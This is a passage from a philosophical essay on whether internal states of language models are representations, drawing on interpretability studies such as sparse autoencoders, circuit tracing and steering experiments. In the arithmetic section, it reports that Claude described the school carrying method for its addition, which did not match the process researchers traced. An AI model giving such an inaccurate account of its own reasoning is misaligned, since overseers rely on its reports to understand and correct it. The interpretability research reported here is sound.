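A layer of a language model seems to carry information about far more features than it has activation values. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which each feature has its own direction in the space of activations and these directions overlap. Any single value then varies with many unrelated features, so a researcher learns little by looking at it alone.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites a layer's activations $x$ as a sum of directions $d_i$ from a long list, each with a strength $f_i$ of zero or more:

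$$x \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n$$

Training reduces the error in this sum plus a penalty on the strengths,

$$\lVert x - \textstyle\sum_i f_i d_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \textstyle\sum_i f_i$$

so that most strengths are zero on any one input. Suppose a layer has two numbers and the list contains the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activation (2, 0) is twice the first direction, but it is also three times the first plus one of each of the others. The penalty is 2λ for the first description and 5λ for the second, so the autoencoder settles on the first. Nobody tells it what the directions should stand for. Researchers read the passages that activate each feature most strongly, and label it afterwards.

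In 2024, researchers at Anthropic applied this method to its model Claude 3 Sonnet. As Beckmann and Queloz recount, the researchers found millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. This feature was active when text in any of several languages named or described the bridge, and when the input was a picture of it. Similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks activated it only weakly. When the researchers amplified the feature, Claude steered every conversation towards the bridge and named it as the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

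This feature easily meets Yetman's information condition, and the steering shows that later layers respond to it. The steering is much weaker evidence for the behaviour condition, because it used an artificially strong activation to make the model talk about the bridge at absurd moments, which the feature does not ordinarily help the model to do. Robust behaviour related to the bridge would include giving its colour, city and length. A better test would be to replace the feature with one for the Brooklyn Bridge and ask the model which city the bridge is in.

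It is also easy to read too much into labels. Millière and Buckner compare decoding a network to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but the pond does not represent the word. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on networks with random weights, and an automatic scoring method rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained networks. As with probes, some success is possible with random weights because they preserve information about the words in the input. A feature that responds to a description, a translation and a photograph of the same bridge is harder to get from random weights, because those inputs share no words.

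Barez and colleagues list further problems, including duplicate features, features that are never active, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. A feature's label is best treated as a hypothesis about what the feature represents, to be tested by intervening on the feature.

### Recall in two steps

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) moved from single features to the connections between them, using a method called *circuit tracing* on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They trained a substitute for part of the model's calculation, built from 30 million features, so that they could follow which features raise or lower which others on a given prompt. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, only redescribes activations. On each prompt, they added a correction for what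 the substitute missed and copied the original model's *attention* patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, without explaining them. This produced a graph of influences, which they checked by intervening on the real model.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The graph contained a path matching this two-step reasoning, through features for Texas, and also a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

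When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed features that promote naming a capital, it gave completions that were not capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". No memorised sentence about Dallas ends that way, so the model reached its answer at least partly through an internal state that it treats as identifying the US state. Replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes required activating the replacement features more strongly.

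A single prompt can't establish robust behaviour, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested the same kind of recall more widely with a simpler tool, the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how a tiny change in the activations $h$ at one token affects the final layer at that token and later ones, and averaged the effects over a thousand prompts:

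$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t$$

Combining this with the model's last step, which turns activations into token probabilities, gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens picked out "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the activations' readings along the spider and ant directions and left everything else unchanged. For example, readings of 3 for spider and 0.5 for ant would become 0.5 for spider and 3 for ant. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

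They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, each time swapping in a random alternative of the same kind. The answer changed to match the new intermediate in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

The model seems to use "spider" before it has worked out "8". The researchers also swapped the answers directly, at different depths, and found that swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier. They ran this check because the spider direction might point partly towards "8", in which case swapping it would just replace the answer.

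They also built a second direction for each intermediate, using prompts that hinted at it in different ways and asked different questions about it. Swapping the part of this direction that the lens could express changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. This is some evidence of robustness, because a state tied to one wording would not have transferred. The intermediate states in these Claude models therefore meet the information and role conditions, and they meet the behaviour condition for simple factual questions. The failed swaps remain unexplained. Some of the concepts may have no single-token name, and the model may sometimes reach the answer without using the intermediate.

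An independent check gave less clear results. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tried some of the paper's experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. Swapping the intermediate had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. His findings appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), a set of outside responses that Anthropic published.

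Nanda's suggested explanation is that a model answering a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne might activate a general direction for French things and another for capital cities. The sum could be close to "Paris" without the model representing a specific country. He does not think this explains the Claude results, because the intermediate swap worked earlier there, and he suspects that his questions were too easy. For Qwen, though, it is still unclear whether the state represents France or something vaguer.

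### Planning a rhyme

When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. It then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model, which writes one word at a time, to improvise, choosing a rhyming word only when it got to the end of the line.

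When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features at the line break, the model tended to end with "habit" instead and wrote a different line leading up to it. They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In the carrot couplet, the same intervention had no effect at any token other than the line break.

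Outsiders cannot repeat this experiment, because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) designed a version that needs less computation and ran it on 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. They collected 105 opening lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ing" or "-ight", and averaged the activations over 85 of each family's lines. They then subtracted one family's average from another's to get a steering direction, and added it to the activations at a single token near the end of the first line.

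Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google, continued "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards the rhyme "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Across the models, steering generally produced the target rhyme about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering.

They also tested whether the words in the middle of a line make the rhyme at its end more likely. They took lines the models had written, removed the opening line and the final word, and had the model supply a new final word. One such fragment was "And stood for years, enduring every", which doesn't reveal that the line was meant to rhyme with "sick". Every model still chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance, so the earlier words had already made the rhyme more likely.

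It is less obvious what the state represents. Steering by rhyme family could work by changing the model's record of how the first line ended, a fact about the input that the model could use throughout the second line. The rabbit experiment is harder to explain this way. "Rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it", so a record of the first line's sound would be the same for both, yet changing from one to the other changed the second line. The state there seems to represent a particular word the model has yet to write.

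Yetman's four conditions do not quite fit such a state, because they cover only states that register how things are. The state carries information about the last word and plays a causal role in the words before it, but it carries that information because it helps to bring the last word about. In this respect it is more like the squirrel's goal than a map of the route. A defender of the conditions could add an account of goals. Even without one, the experiments support the claim that a stand-in guides behaviour.

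Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their tool missed some. Nanda failed to find them in Qwen 3.6 27B with the Jacobian lens, and he suggests experimenter error or a weaker model as possible reasons. Maar and colleagues steered rhymes in the earlier Qwen 3 models, so the lens may have missed the features.

### Recombining parts

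To explain systematic behaviour, researchers need to show that a model can change one element of a thought-like structure while keeping the rest. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a request for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found separate groups of features for the operation (giving an opposite), the word it applied to, and the language of the answer.

Researchers replaced three groups of features, one at a time, in a model asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages. Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features made the model produce a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt, even though the "opposite" and "synonym" features both came from English prompts. Replacing the features for small size with features for heat made it produce the opposite of "hot", again in the language of the prompt. Replacing the language features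 changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning.

The same state for "synonym" can thus combine with inputs in three languages, which is good evidence for the behaviour and role conditions. However, the synonym features took effect only at around four times their natural strength, and the reported swap used six times. Such strong activations could have opened a pathway that the model doesn't ordinarily use, as in Grant and colleagues' small network. An accidental pathway is less likely to give the right word in three languages, but the experiment does not rule it out.

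To represent "Jerry loves Paul", a model needs more than a list of active features, since "Paul loves Jerry" would activate the same ones. It has to *bind* each name to a role. Gurnee and colleagues say their lens can't detect this binding. It may show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all present, but not how they are related.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied binding directly in *Mixing Mechanisms*. Given a list of who loves what and the question "Who loves pie?", a model could retrieve the answer by position. For example, if pie is in the second pair, the model retrieves the name from the second pair. Earlier work had found that models do this with short lists. In longer lists, this method became unreliable for pairs in the middle, and the models also used the word "pie" itself to retrieve the name bound to it, as well as a more direct pointer to the name. The researchers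 tested nine models on ten tasks and found the same mixture. A simple model combining the three methods closely predicted the language models' answers.

These states carry the right information, and intervening on them changes the model's answers, so they meet most of the conditions for a representation. But their content is partly a position in the list, such as "second pair", rather than a description such as "the one who loves pie". A model that relied only on positions would answer correctly for short lists but start to mix people up in long ones. This is a limited kind of systematicity that a theory of neatly rearrangeable symbols would not have predicted.

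In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how models apply rules to new symbols. A prompt might contain "dog, tree, dog" and "lamp, spoon, lamp", followed by "cup, river". To continue with "cup", a model has to apply the pattern A, B, A to words that have not appeared in it before. The researchers traced three stages in Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta. Some early components replaced the words with their roles, A or B. Others in the middle layers continued the pattern of roles, and later ones retrieved the word that filled the predicted role. When the researchers copied these components' outputs between prompts with different rules, the model's predictions changed as the roles implied.

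A state that marks "cup" as A is a strong candidate for a representation of an abstract role. It appears to meet the information and role conditions. However, the task is very simple, and the result does not show that the model uses the same roles to track who did what in a story.

Such a mechanism can build on a shortcut. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small network on lines of code such as "a = 5, b = a", then asked it for the value of a variable. The network first guessed among the numbers, then favoured assignments near the start of the program, and only later learned to follow the chain from one variable to the next.

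### One state, several uses

A representation explains flexible behaviour if the model uses the same state for different purposes. For example, a model that uses the same state for "large" in every language does not have to learn each fact about size separately in each one.

Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active for paragraphs with those active for their translations. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. This overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle layers, where translations shared more features than unrelated paragraphs did. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese, which do not share an alphabet.

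The languages share these features only partly. In the "opposite of small" prompts, 20 of the 27 features the researchers had labelled as multilingual were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential in all three. The shared features were also more directly connected to English words than to words in the other two languages. In a similar test on a Chinese prompt, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the lens directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer". The model's Chinese answer changed from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long").

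Nanda replicated the multilingual effect in Qwen. He warns that English words might rank highly in the lens only because they are more common. That would weaken the claim that the models work in English by default, but it wouldn't explain why changing an "English" state changes a Chinese answer.

In the broadest test, Gurnee and colleagues took prompts that asked for France's capital, language and continent, and made the same swap from France to China in each. The model gave China's capital, language and continent. They then ran 192 such tests, covering sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 tests (40%), and in 101 (53%) when they doubled its strength.

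Yetman claimed that Maria's map should help explain every trip she makes across Toronto. The state for France is the closest match to this that anyone has found in a language model, because the model uses that one state to answer several questions, and changing it changes all the answers to fit. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. They mostly failed where the lens had barely detected the original concept, so the model may use another state for numbers, or the same kind of state in a form that the lens can't detect.

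### What the "workspace" leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues interpret these results using *global workspace theory*, a theory about the human brain. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that your brain adjusts your posture and breathing without your noticing, but you can describe an image that pops into your head and reason with it. According to the theory, information becomes available for description and reasoning when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. The researchers argue that the states the lens detects play a similar role in Claude. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

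Their most useful evidence for Yetman's question is that some uses of information do not depend on these states. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The pattern held across eight passages.

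In a second experiment, Sonnet continued a text with lines of equal width, which requires keeping track of how many characters it has written. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not affect where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the number of characters, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

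So the model must have at least two states that carry information about the line's length, or about the language of a passage. It uses one to answer questions and draw inferences, and another to write the next word. A researcher who intervened only on the first would find no effect on the writing, and might wrongly conclude that no representation guided it. Researchers have to check the conditions separately for each state and each behaviour, as Harding's account requires.

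Suppressing the states altogether also harmed some tasks much more than others. At each token, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on sorting texts by sentiment and finding answers in a passage barely declined. Summaries, translations and analogies got much worse.

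The lens directions account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. For the intermediate answers in two-step questions, altering the rest of the activations changed the final answer on only 28% of trials, and on 6% when the researchers stopped the alteration from feeding back into the lens directions. Most of what a probe could read from these activations therefore has little to do with the answer.

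In their part of the commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache see close parallels with the human workspace. They also point out that the model has no body, no lasting memory of episodes and no equivalent of the loops that sustain activity in the brain. Yetman's thesis does not depend on who is right about the comparison. If anything, the state that controls line breaks is a clearer case of a sub-personal representation, since the model can use it without being able to report it.

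### Adding numbers

The methods language models use for arithmetic appear to be messier than a clean algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the total as roughly 92. Another represented the final digits, 6 and 9, and the fact that the sum must end in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had reached its answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. This explanation did not match the process they had traced.

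Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. In several open models, they found neurons that each responded to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and promoted the answers compatible with it. No single neuron was reliable, but together they accounted for most of the models' accuracy on arithmetic. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics", as distinct from a general algorithm or memorised sums.

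Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order. In three models, the activations for a number $a$ followed a helix, which they described with a straight line for the number's size and circles with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100:

$$a \mapsto \left(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right)$$

On the circle with period 10, a number's angle depends only on its last digit. The angle for 36 is 6/10 of a turn and the angle for 59 is 9/10. Adding them gives 15/10, which is equivalent to half a turn, the angle for 5 and so for the sum, 95. Replacing activations with values from the helix preserved much of the models' ability to add.

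The two findings are partly compatible, because the helix describes how a model encodes numbers, while the heuristics describe what individual neurons do with the code. A neuron that responds to numbers ending in 6 could use the circle with period 10, and one that responds to a range could use the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark disagree with Nikankin and colleagues about whether the model gets from the encoded numbers to the answer by a general method of adding angles or by many partial rules. On either account, the inputs to the process meet the conditions for representing numbers, at least for simple sums.

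Claude's procedure also contains a small look-up table for adding single digits. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model uses the same table on text with no plus sign. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, the feature for "6 plus 9" was active when the model predicted the year of volume 36. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. The model looked up the answer, but it first had to represent the two digits and recognise that the citation called for adding them. Retrieval was one step in a process that used representations, so finding a table inside a model does not by itself support the sceptic's view.

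Gurnee and colleagues examined Opus 4.5 as it calculated a longer expression, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers, and activation patching confirmed that each value had a causal effect at about the depth where it appeared. Nanda's team could not reproduce the arithmetic result in Qwen.

### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

A network can perform a task well despite having a poor model of the domain. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained networks from scratch on taxi directions in Manhattan, and the networks almost always proposed turns that existed. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' routes, it contained streets that do not exist, some of which would have to pass over others. When the researchers forced the networks to take a few detours, many of their routes failed.

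In 2025, researchers trained a network on the orbits of simulated planets, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to output the forces acting on the planets and looked for a formula that fitted its outputs. The formula they found was not Newton's law of gravitation, and a different sample of solar systems yielded a different formula.

Neither network was a language model, and the one trained only on orbits did not particularly need to represent forces. The studies count against inferring from accurate predictions that a network represents a whole map or a law, but not against states such as the one for Texas, which researchers tested by changing it.

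The same caution applies to the results on Claude. Swapping France for China changed the answers to several questions, but across all the subjects tested, fewer than half of the individual swaps succeeded at normal strength. These results do not yet show that the model has a coherent body of geographical knowledge organised around each country. The behaviour condition is met for particular questions, and nobody has tested whether the answers stay consistent with one another across a long conversation.

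### From the models studied to newer ones

None of these experiments used the newest models. Claude 3.5 Haiku is two years old, and the 2026 workspace study mainly used Sonnet 4.5. Researchers extending a result to another model have to decide how much of it should carry over, because a mechanism can recur while its details change. For example, *A Implies B* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B contain "analogous but not identical" mechanisms for solving problems in propositional logic.

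Rhyme planning has the widest support, since it appeared in 23 models of different sizes from four families. States shared across languages also appeared in both Claude and Qwen. The evidence for two-step recall is good within the Claude 4.5 models but doubtful outside them. The findings on number codes and binding come from several open models, mostly tested on short, artificial prompts.

A particular layer or direction carries over much less well to other models. In Sonnet 4.5, the lens began to give meaningful readings about 38% of the way through the model, and near the end it stopped being informative about intermediate steps. Nanda found similar but messier bands in Qwen. A researcher would have to find the states again in each new model and then repeat the intervention.

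Access is a bigger obstacle than computing time, because only the developers can intervene on models whose weights they keep private. Nanda's team computed a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion weights in about an hour, although they did not check it thoroughly.

Newer models also often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which may change where the relevant states are. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the lens directions in Sonnet 4.5, its performance on school mathematics problems fell far less if it could write down its working. A model that has written "21" no longer needs to hold 21 in its activations between steps. To explain how such a model solves a problem, researchers would have to examine both the text it writes and the states that determine what it writes next.

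## Does calling a state a representation explain more than calling it a cause?

When researchers replaced Claude's features for Texas with features for California, its answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". A critic can accept this result and still ask what we gain by saying that the original state *represented* Texas. The state may have been only a *causal mediator*, an internal state on the causal path from input to output. Any representation that guides behaviour is a causal mediator, but a state can be one without standing for anything.

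The neuroscientist John Krakauer and the philosopher William Ramsey have raised this objection about the brain, in response to the framework in *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024).

### Evidence for representations in the brain

Neuroscientists say, for example, that activity in the fusiform face area, a brain region, represents faces. According to Pohl and colleagues, neuroscientists support such claims by trying to show that the neural response has four properties. It should be *sensitive* to the feature, meaning it carries information about it. It should be *specific*, meaning it varies mostly when the feature does. It should be *invariant* to other features, such as the position or lighting of the face. And it should be *functional*, meaning it makes the information available to other processes.

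Pohl and colleagues define sensitivity and specificity with mutual information, where $s$ is the feature and $r$ is the response:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)}$$

Suppose we apply this to a language model, and $s$ is whether the subject of a sentence is plural, which it is half the time. An internal state has four equally common values, each occurring only with one combination of number (singular or plural) and formality (formal or informal text). The state carries 1 bit about number, which is all the information there is about it, so its sensitivity is 1. But the state's entropy is 2 bits, so its specificity is only 1/2. The other bit comes from formality, so the state also lacks invariance.

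Functionality is about whether the system later uses the information a state carries. Activity might spill over from one part of the brain into a neighbouring part that plays no role in judging whether an apple is ripe. The neighbouring part would then carry information about ripeness, but the brain would not use it.

The journal version, *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl and colleagues, 2026), is more modest. It presents the four as dimensions for classifying findings, not as requirements, and does not claim that findings in one region of the space they define are stronger evidence than findings in another. Krakauer and Ramsey's objection still applies to anyone who treats the four together as enough to establish a representation.

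### The doorbell

According to Sprevak and Fallon, Krakauer and Ramsey think that Pohl and colleagues overstate how much neural representations help us to explain and predict, because explanations in terms of causal mediators have equivalent benefits. Krakauer and Ramsey want a higher standard of evidence for calling a state a representation, and think it should depend on, for example, how higher-level operations "consume" the state.

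The doorbells in a block of flats show why one might want a higher standard. A wire connects each button at the street door to the bell in one flat. The current in wire 3 carries information about whether someone is pressing button 3. It hardly varies for any other reason, it is the same whoever presses the button, and it makes the bell ring, so it does well on all four of Pohl and colleagues' dimensions. If an electrician swapped wires 3 and 5, pressing button 3 would ring the bell in flat 5, just as replacing Texas with California produced "Sacramento".

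Pressing the doorbell button for flat 3 causes a current, and the current rings the bell. Saying that the current represents a visitor to flat 3 would add nothing to this explanation. Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* reports Ramsey's view that a theory on which representations are "mere causal relays" no longer addresses what it was supposed to explain.

Researchers who study networks often describe their own results in causal terms. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) uses the phrase "causal mediation" for activation patching. It had the model Gemma-4-26B choose between an option that matched an example in its objects and one that matched it in the relations between objects. The researchers patched one *attention head* (a component that moves information between tokens) at a time. Most heads made hardly any difference to the choice, while a few accounted for nearly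 all of the effect. This shows which heads affect the choice, but not that they represent anything, since a wire can also affect what a system does without representing anything.

In neuroscience, it is hard to establish even that a state is a causal mediator. Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, discuss a way of estimating how strongly a neural response $r$ affects behaviour $b$ from how each varies with a stimulus $s$:

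$$\text{effect of } r \text{ on } b = \frac{\text{cov}(s,b)}{\text{cov}(s,r)}$$

If one more unit of stimulus adds 2 units of neural response and 6 units of behaviour, each unit of neural response seems to add 3 units of behaviour. But this assumes that the stimulus affects behaviour only through that response. If half of the effect bypasses it, each unit of neural response adds only 1.5 units of behaviour. Jones and Kording argue that words like "representation" and "encoding" are popular because they suggest that neuroscientists have traced the causal chain, which they can't do with the usual experiments.

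Researchers can change a language model's state directly, but they can still misread the result, because an activation patched in from another run can change the output for reasons unrelated to its content. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examines how models explain their own decisions when those decisions were influenced by a cue in the prompt. The researchers traced most of an effect to a few components, decoded the cue almost perfectly from the activations, and changed the explanation by patching. But in the main analysis, which covered three models, none of these results held up as evidence that the explanation depended on the cue once they added controls.

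### What the later processes do

Now suppose the owners of the block install a digital panel. When a visitor enters a flat number, the panel stores it and uses it to display the resident's name, send the lift to the right floor and unlock the right door. If an engineer changes the stored 3 to a 5, all three change to match flat 5. It is much more natural to say the stored number stands for a flat, because several processes use it, each combines it with other information, such as the list of residents, and what each does makes sense if the number is about that flat.

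This is one way to understand the requirement that later processes consume a state as a representation. A single successful intervention can't show that a state in a language model meets this requirement, because crossing the wires in the old building also has the expected effect. Researchers need to see what several later processes do with the same state. The best example so far is the state for France in Claude. When researchers replaced it with the state for China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent, so the state resembles the number in the panel more than the current in the wire.

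A similar test works for states that represent something to be done. Sprevak and Fallon report Zina Ward's view that a representation such as a motor command differs from a state that simply triggers an event because it can bring about its outcome without being tied to one specific behaviour. Claude's state for a planned rhyme seems to meet this test. A state that merely triggered the word "green" would have produced it immediately, but when researchers activated "green" in different poems, the model often wrote a line that ended with "green", with different words leading up to it each time.

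### Prediction without a list

Yetman's squirrel example suggests a reply to Krakauer and Ramsey. Attributing content to a state can unify cases that we would have to list one by one if we described only causes, and it lets us predict what new interventions will do.

Suppose researchers have found a state for each of 50 countries, and want to know how each state affects the answers to 6 kinds of question. A list of causes and effects would need 300 entries. If we say which country each state represents, we need only 50 attributions, because we can look up the facts about each country in an atlas. We can also use the attributions to predict what will happen with a seventh kind of question, for example about currencies. Those predictions could be wrong, so when we call the states representations, we claim more than that they have some effect.

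A defender of causal mediators could reply that she doesn't need a list either. She could say that if we copy the state that the word "China" produces into a run about France, the model will answer as if the prompt had said "China". This single rule covers all the same cases without mentioning representation.

However, her rule must be broader if other inputs, such as a description of the country or its name in another language, produce the same state. She could extend the rule to every input that refers to China and every answer that is correct for China. But then she is grouping the causes and effects by their connection to China, and it's hard to see what she still denies by refusing to say that the state stands for China.

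Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, makes a related point about rules. If a network correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs, its answers may conform to the rule that animals with pointy ears are cats, and equally to the rule that animals with slitted pupils are cats. Because the answers fit both rules, we can't use either rule to predict what will happen if we change something inside the network. The philosopher Martin Davies proposed a stronger notion, *tacit knowledge*, which requires a causal structure inside the system that is responsible for the various cases the rule covers. Tacit knowledge does support predictions about interventions.

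Budding cites an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model's output then described passing the Brandenburg Gate on a walk to the tower. If the edit had only replaced the word "Paris" with "Berlin" in one answer, we would have had no reason to expect this. Budding considers the evidence that language models have tacit knowledge convincing but preliminary.

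On this defence, representations are worth positing only where the predictions succeed. If a state has one effect in one kind of case, calling it a representation explains no more than calling it a cause. Many of the swaps in the tests on Claude failed, especially those between numbers, so for numbers a list of causes and effects might still be the more accurate description.

### Egan's gloss

The defender of causal mediators could also say that China appears only in our description of the pattern, not in the mechanism. Egan, who has developed a view of this kind, accepts that the vehicles of representation are real and have effects, but denies that their content is part of the scientific theory.

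For Egan, the theory proper specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the algorithms and structures that compute it, and the features of the environment that reliably correlate with the mechanism's internal states. These are enough to explain why the mechanism succeeds and why it sometimes fails. Content is an *intentional gloss* that scientists add to show how the theory relates to the ability they wanted to explain, such as seeing or grasping.

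Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the state that makes a frog flick out its tongue represents a fly, frog food or a small dark moving thing. Egan thinks the answer depends on what we want to explain. "Fly" is useful for explaining the frog's role in its environment, and "small dark moving thing" for explaining how its visual system works.

All four of Yetman's conditions could go into Egan's theory proper, since they concern information, causes and behaviour. Egan could therefore accept all the evidence that a state in Claude meets them, and still say that "it represents France" is only a convenient summary of that evidence. Yetman has no account of what determines a state's content, so the four conditions give no reason to reject Egan's view.

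Egan still thinks there are limits on what we can say a state represents. We could say that a system's states represent the Dow Jones index only if they tracked the index, which would almost certainly require a causal connection between the two. She also thinks that a gloss can guide research. A vision researcher may call a structure an edge detector before knowing what it computes, and the label helps her look for the mechanism. Many of the labels researchers give features in language models have the same role.

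Egan also treats mathematical content differently from other content. The inputs to a mechanism that adds represent numbers, and she counts this content as part of the theory proper because it belongs to the function the mechanism computes. It seems to follow that a model's states for 36 and 59 really represent numbers when it adds them, while its state for France represents a country only in the gloss on the theory.

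Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's standards but argues that some research meets them. He agrees that content explains something only if scientists use it to tell internal states apart and a natural relation, rather than the scientists' interests, determines it. He takes this to mean that a change in content must change what the system does or how it does it. His example is Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition, in which he argues that the way the brain encodes and decodes faces determines what the states represent.

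Heemskerk's test also helps with language models. Whether a state tracks the subject or the nearest noun affects the model's choice of verb, so we can't just choose the more convenient content. But the difference between describing another state's content as "France" and as "the country called France" may not affect any answer, and Egan's view seems right in that case. Heemskerk only claims that content is explanatory in some studies, so it could still be a gloss in others.

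In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Miłkowski defends content by arguing that agents must be able to misrepresent things to learn from their mistakes. This argument is less helpful for language models, because training corrects a model's mistakes only by fitting its weights to the actual next tokens. That works whether or not any state inside the model has misrepresented something.

### A way to find causes

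In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond asks what the notion of representation helps scientists do. He answers that it lets them use the structure of one domain to model the causal structure of another. He thinks philosophers have been too quick to ask instead what sort of property representation is.

Suppose you found a computer on a beach and wanted to know how it worked. You would probably describe some of its electrical signals as 1s and others as 0s, and some of its circuits as logic gates. If a circuit gives a high voltage only when both inputs are high, you could call it an AND-gate. You could then use logic to work out what a large arrangement of such circuits would do. Researchers have taken a similar approach to the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical relationships. They describe one of its parts, a pin that moves in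 a slot, in terms of an irregularity in the moon's motion. When they disagree about which mathematical function the part computes, they argue about which astronomical relationship it represents.

The researchers in the Dallas study used geography in much the same way. It gave them a reason to look for an internal state connected with Texas, and a prediction about what would happen if they replaced it with one connected with California. In Othello-GPT, researchers could read the board with a linear probe once they changed the proposed content from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours".

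If Richmond is right, Krakauer and Ramsey's claim may be true of a finished explanation but not of the research that leads to it. A complete account of a model might mention only causes, but researchers might never have found those causes without thinking about content.

Richmond concedes that the argument doesn't require the Antikythera mechanism to represent the moon in any philosophically rigorous sense. It therefore justifies Yetman in looking for representations in language models, but doesn't show that the models have them. On this view, Yetman's thesis would be a claim about the models' causal structure, together with a useful way of describing it.

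Calling a state a representation can also obscure how it was produced. *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) argues that talk of representation gives neuroscientists a convenient justification for focusing on distant causes, such as edges and faces, while ignoring the steps between these and the neural response. Similarly, a researcher who labels the state "Texas" can ignore how the earlier layers produced it. This saves a lot of work, but she may then overlook a shortcut in those layers.

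### One word, several concepts

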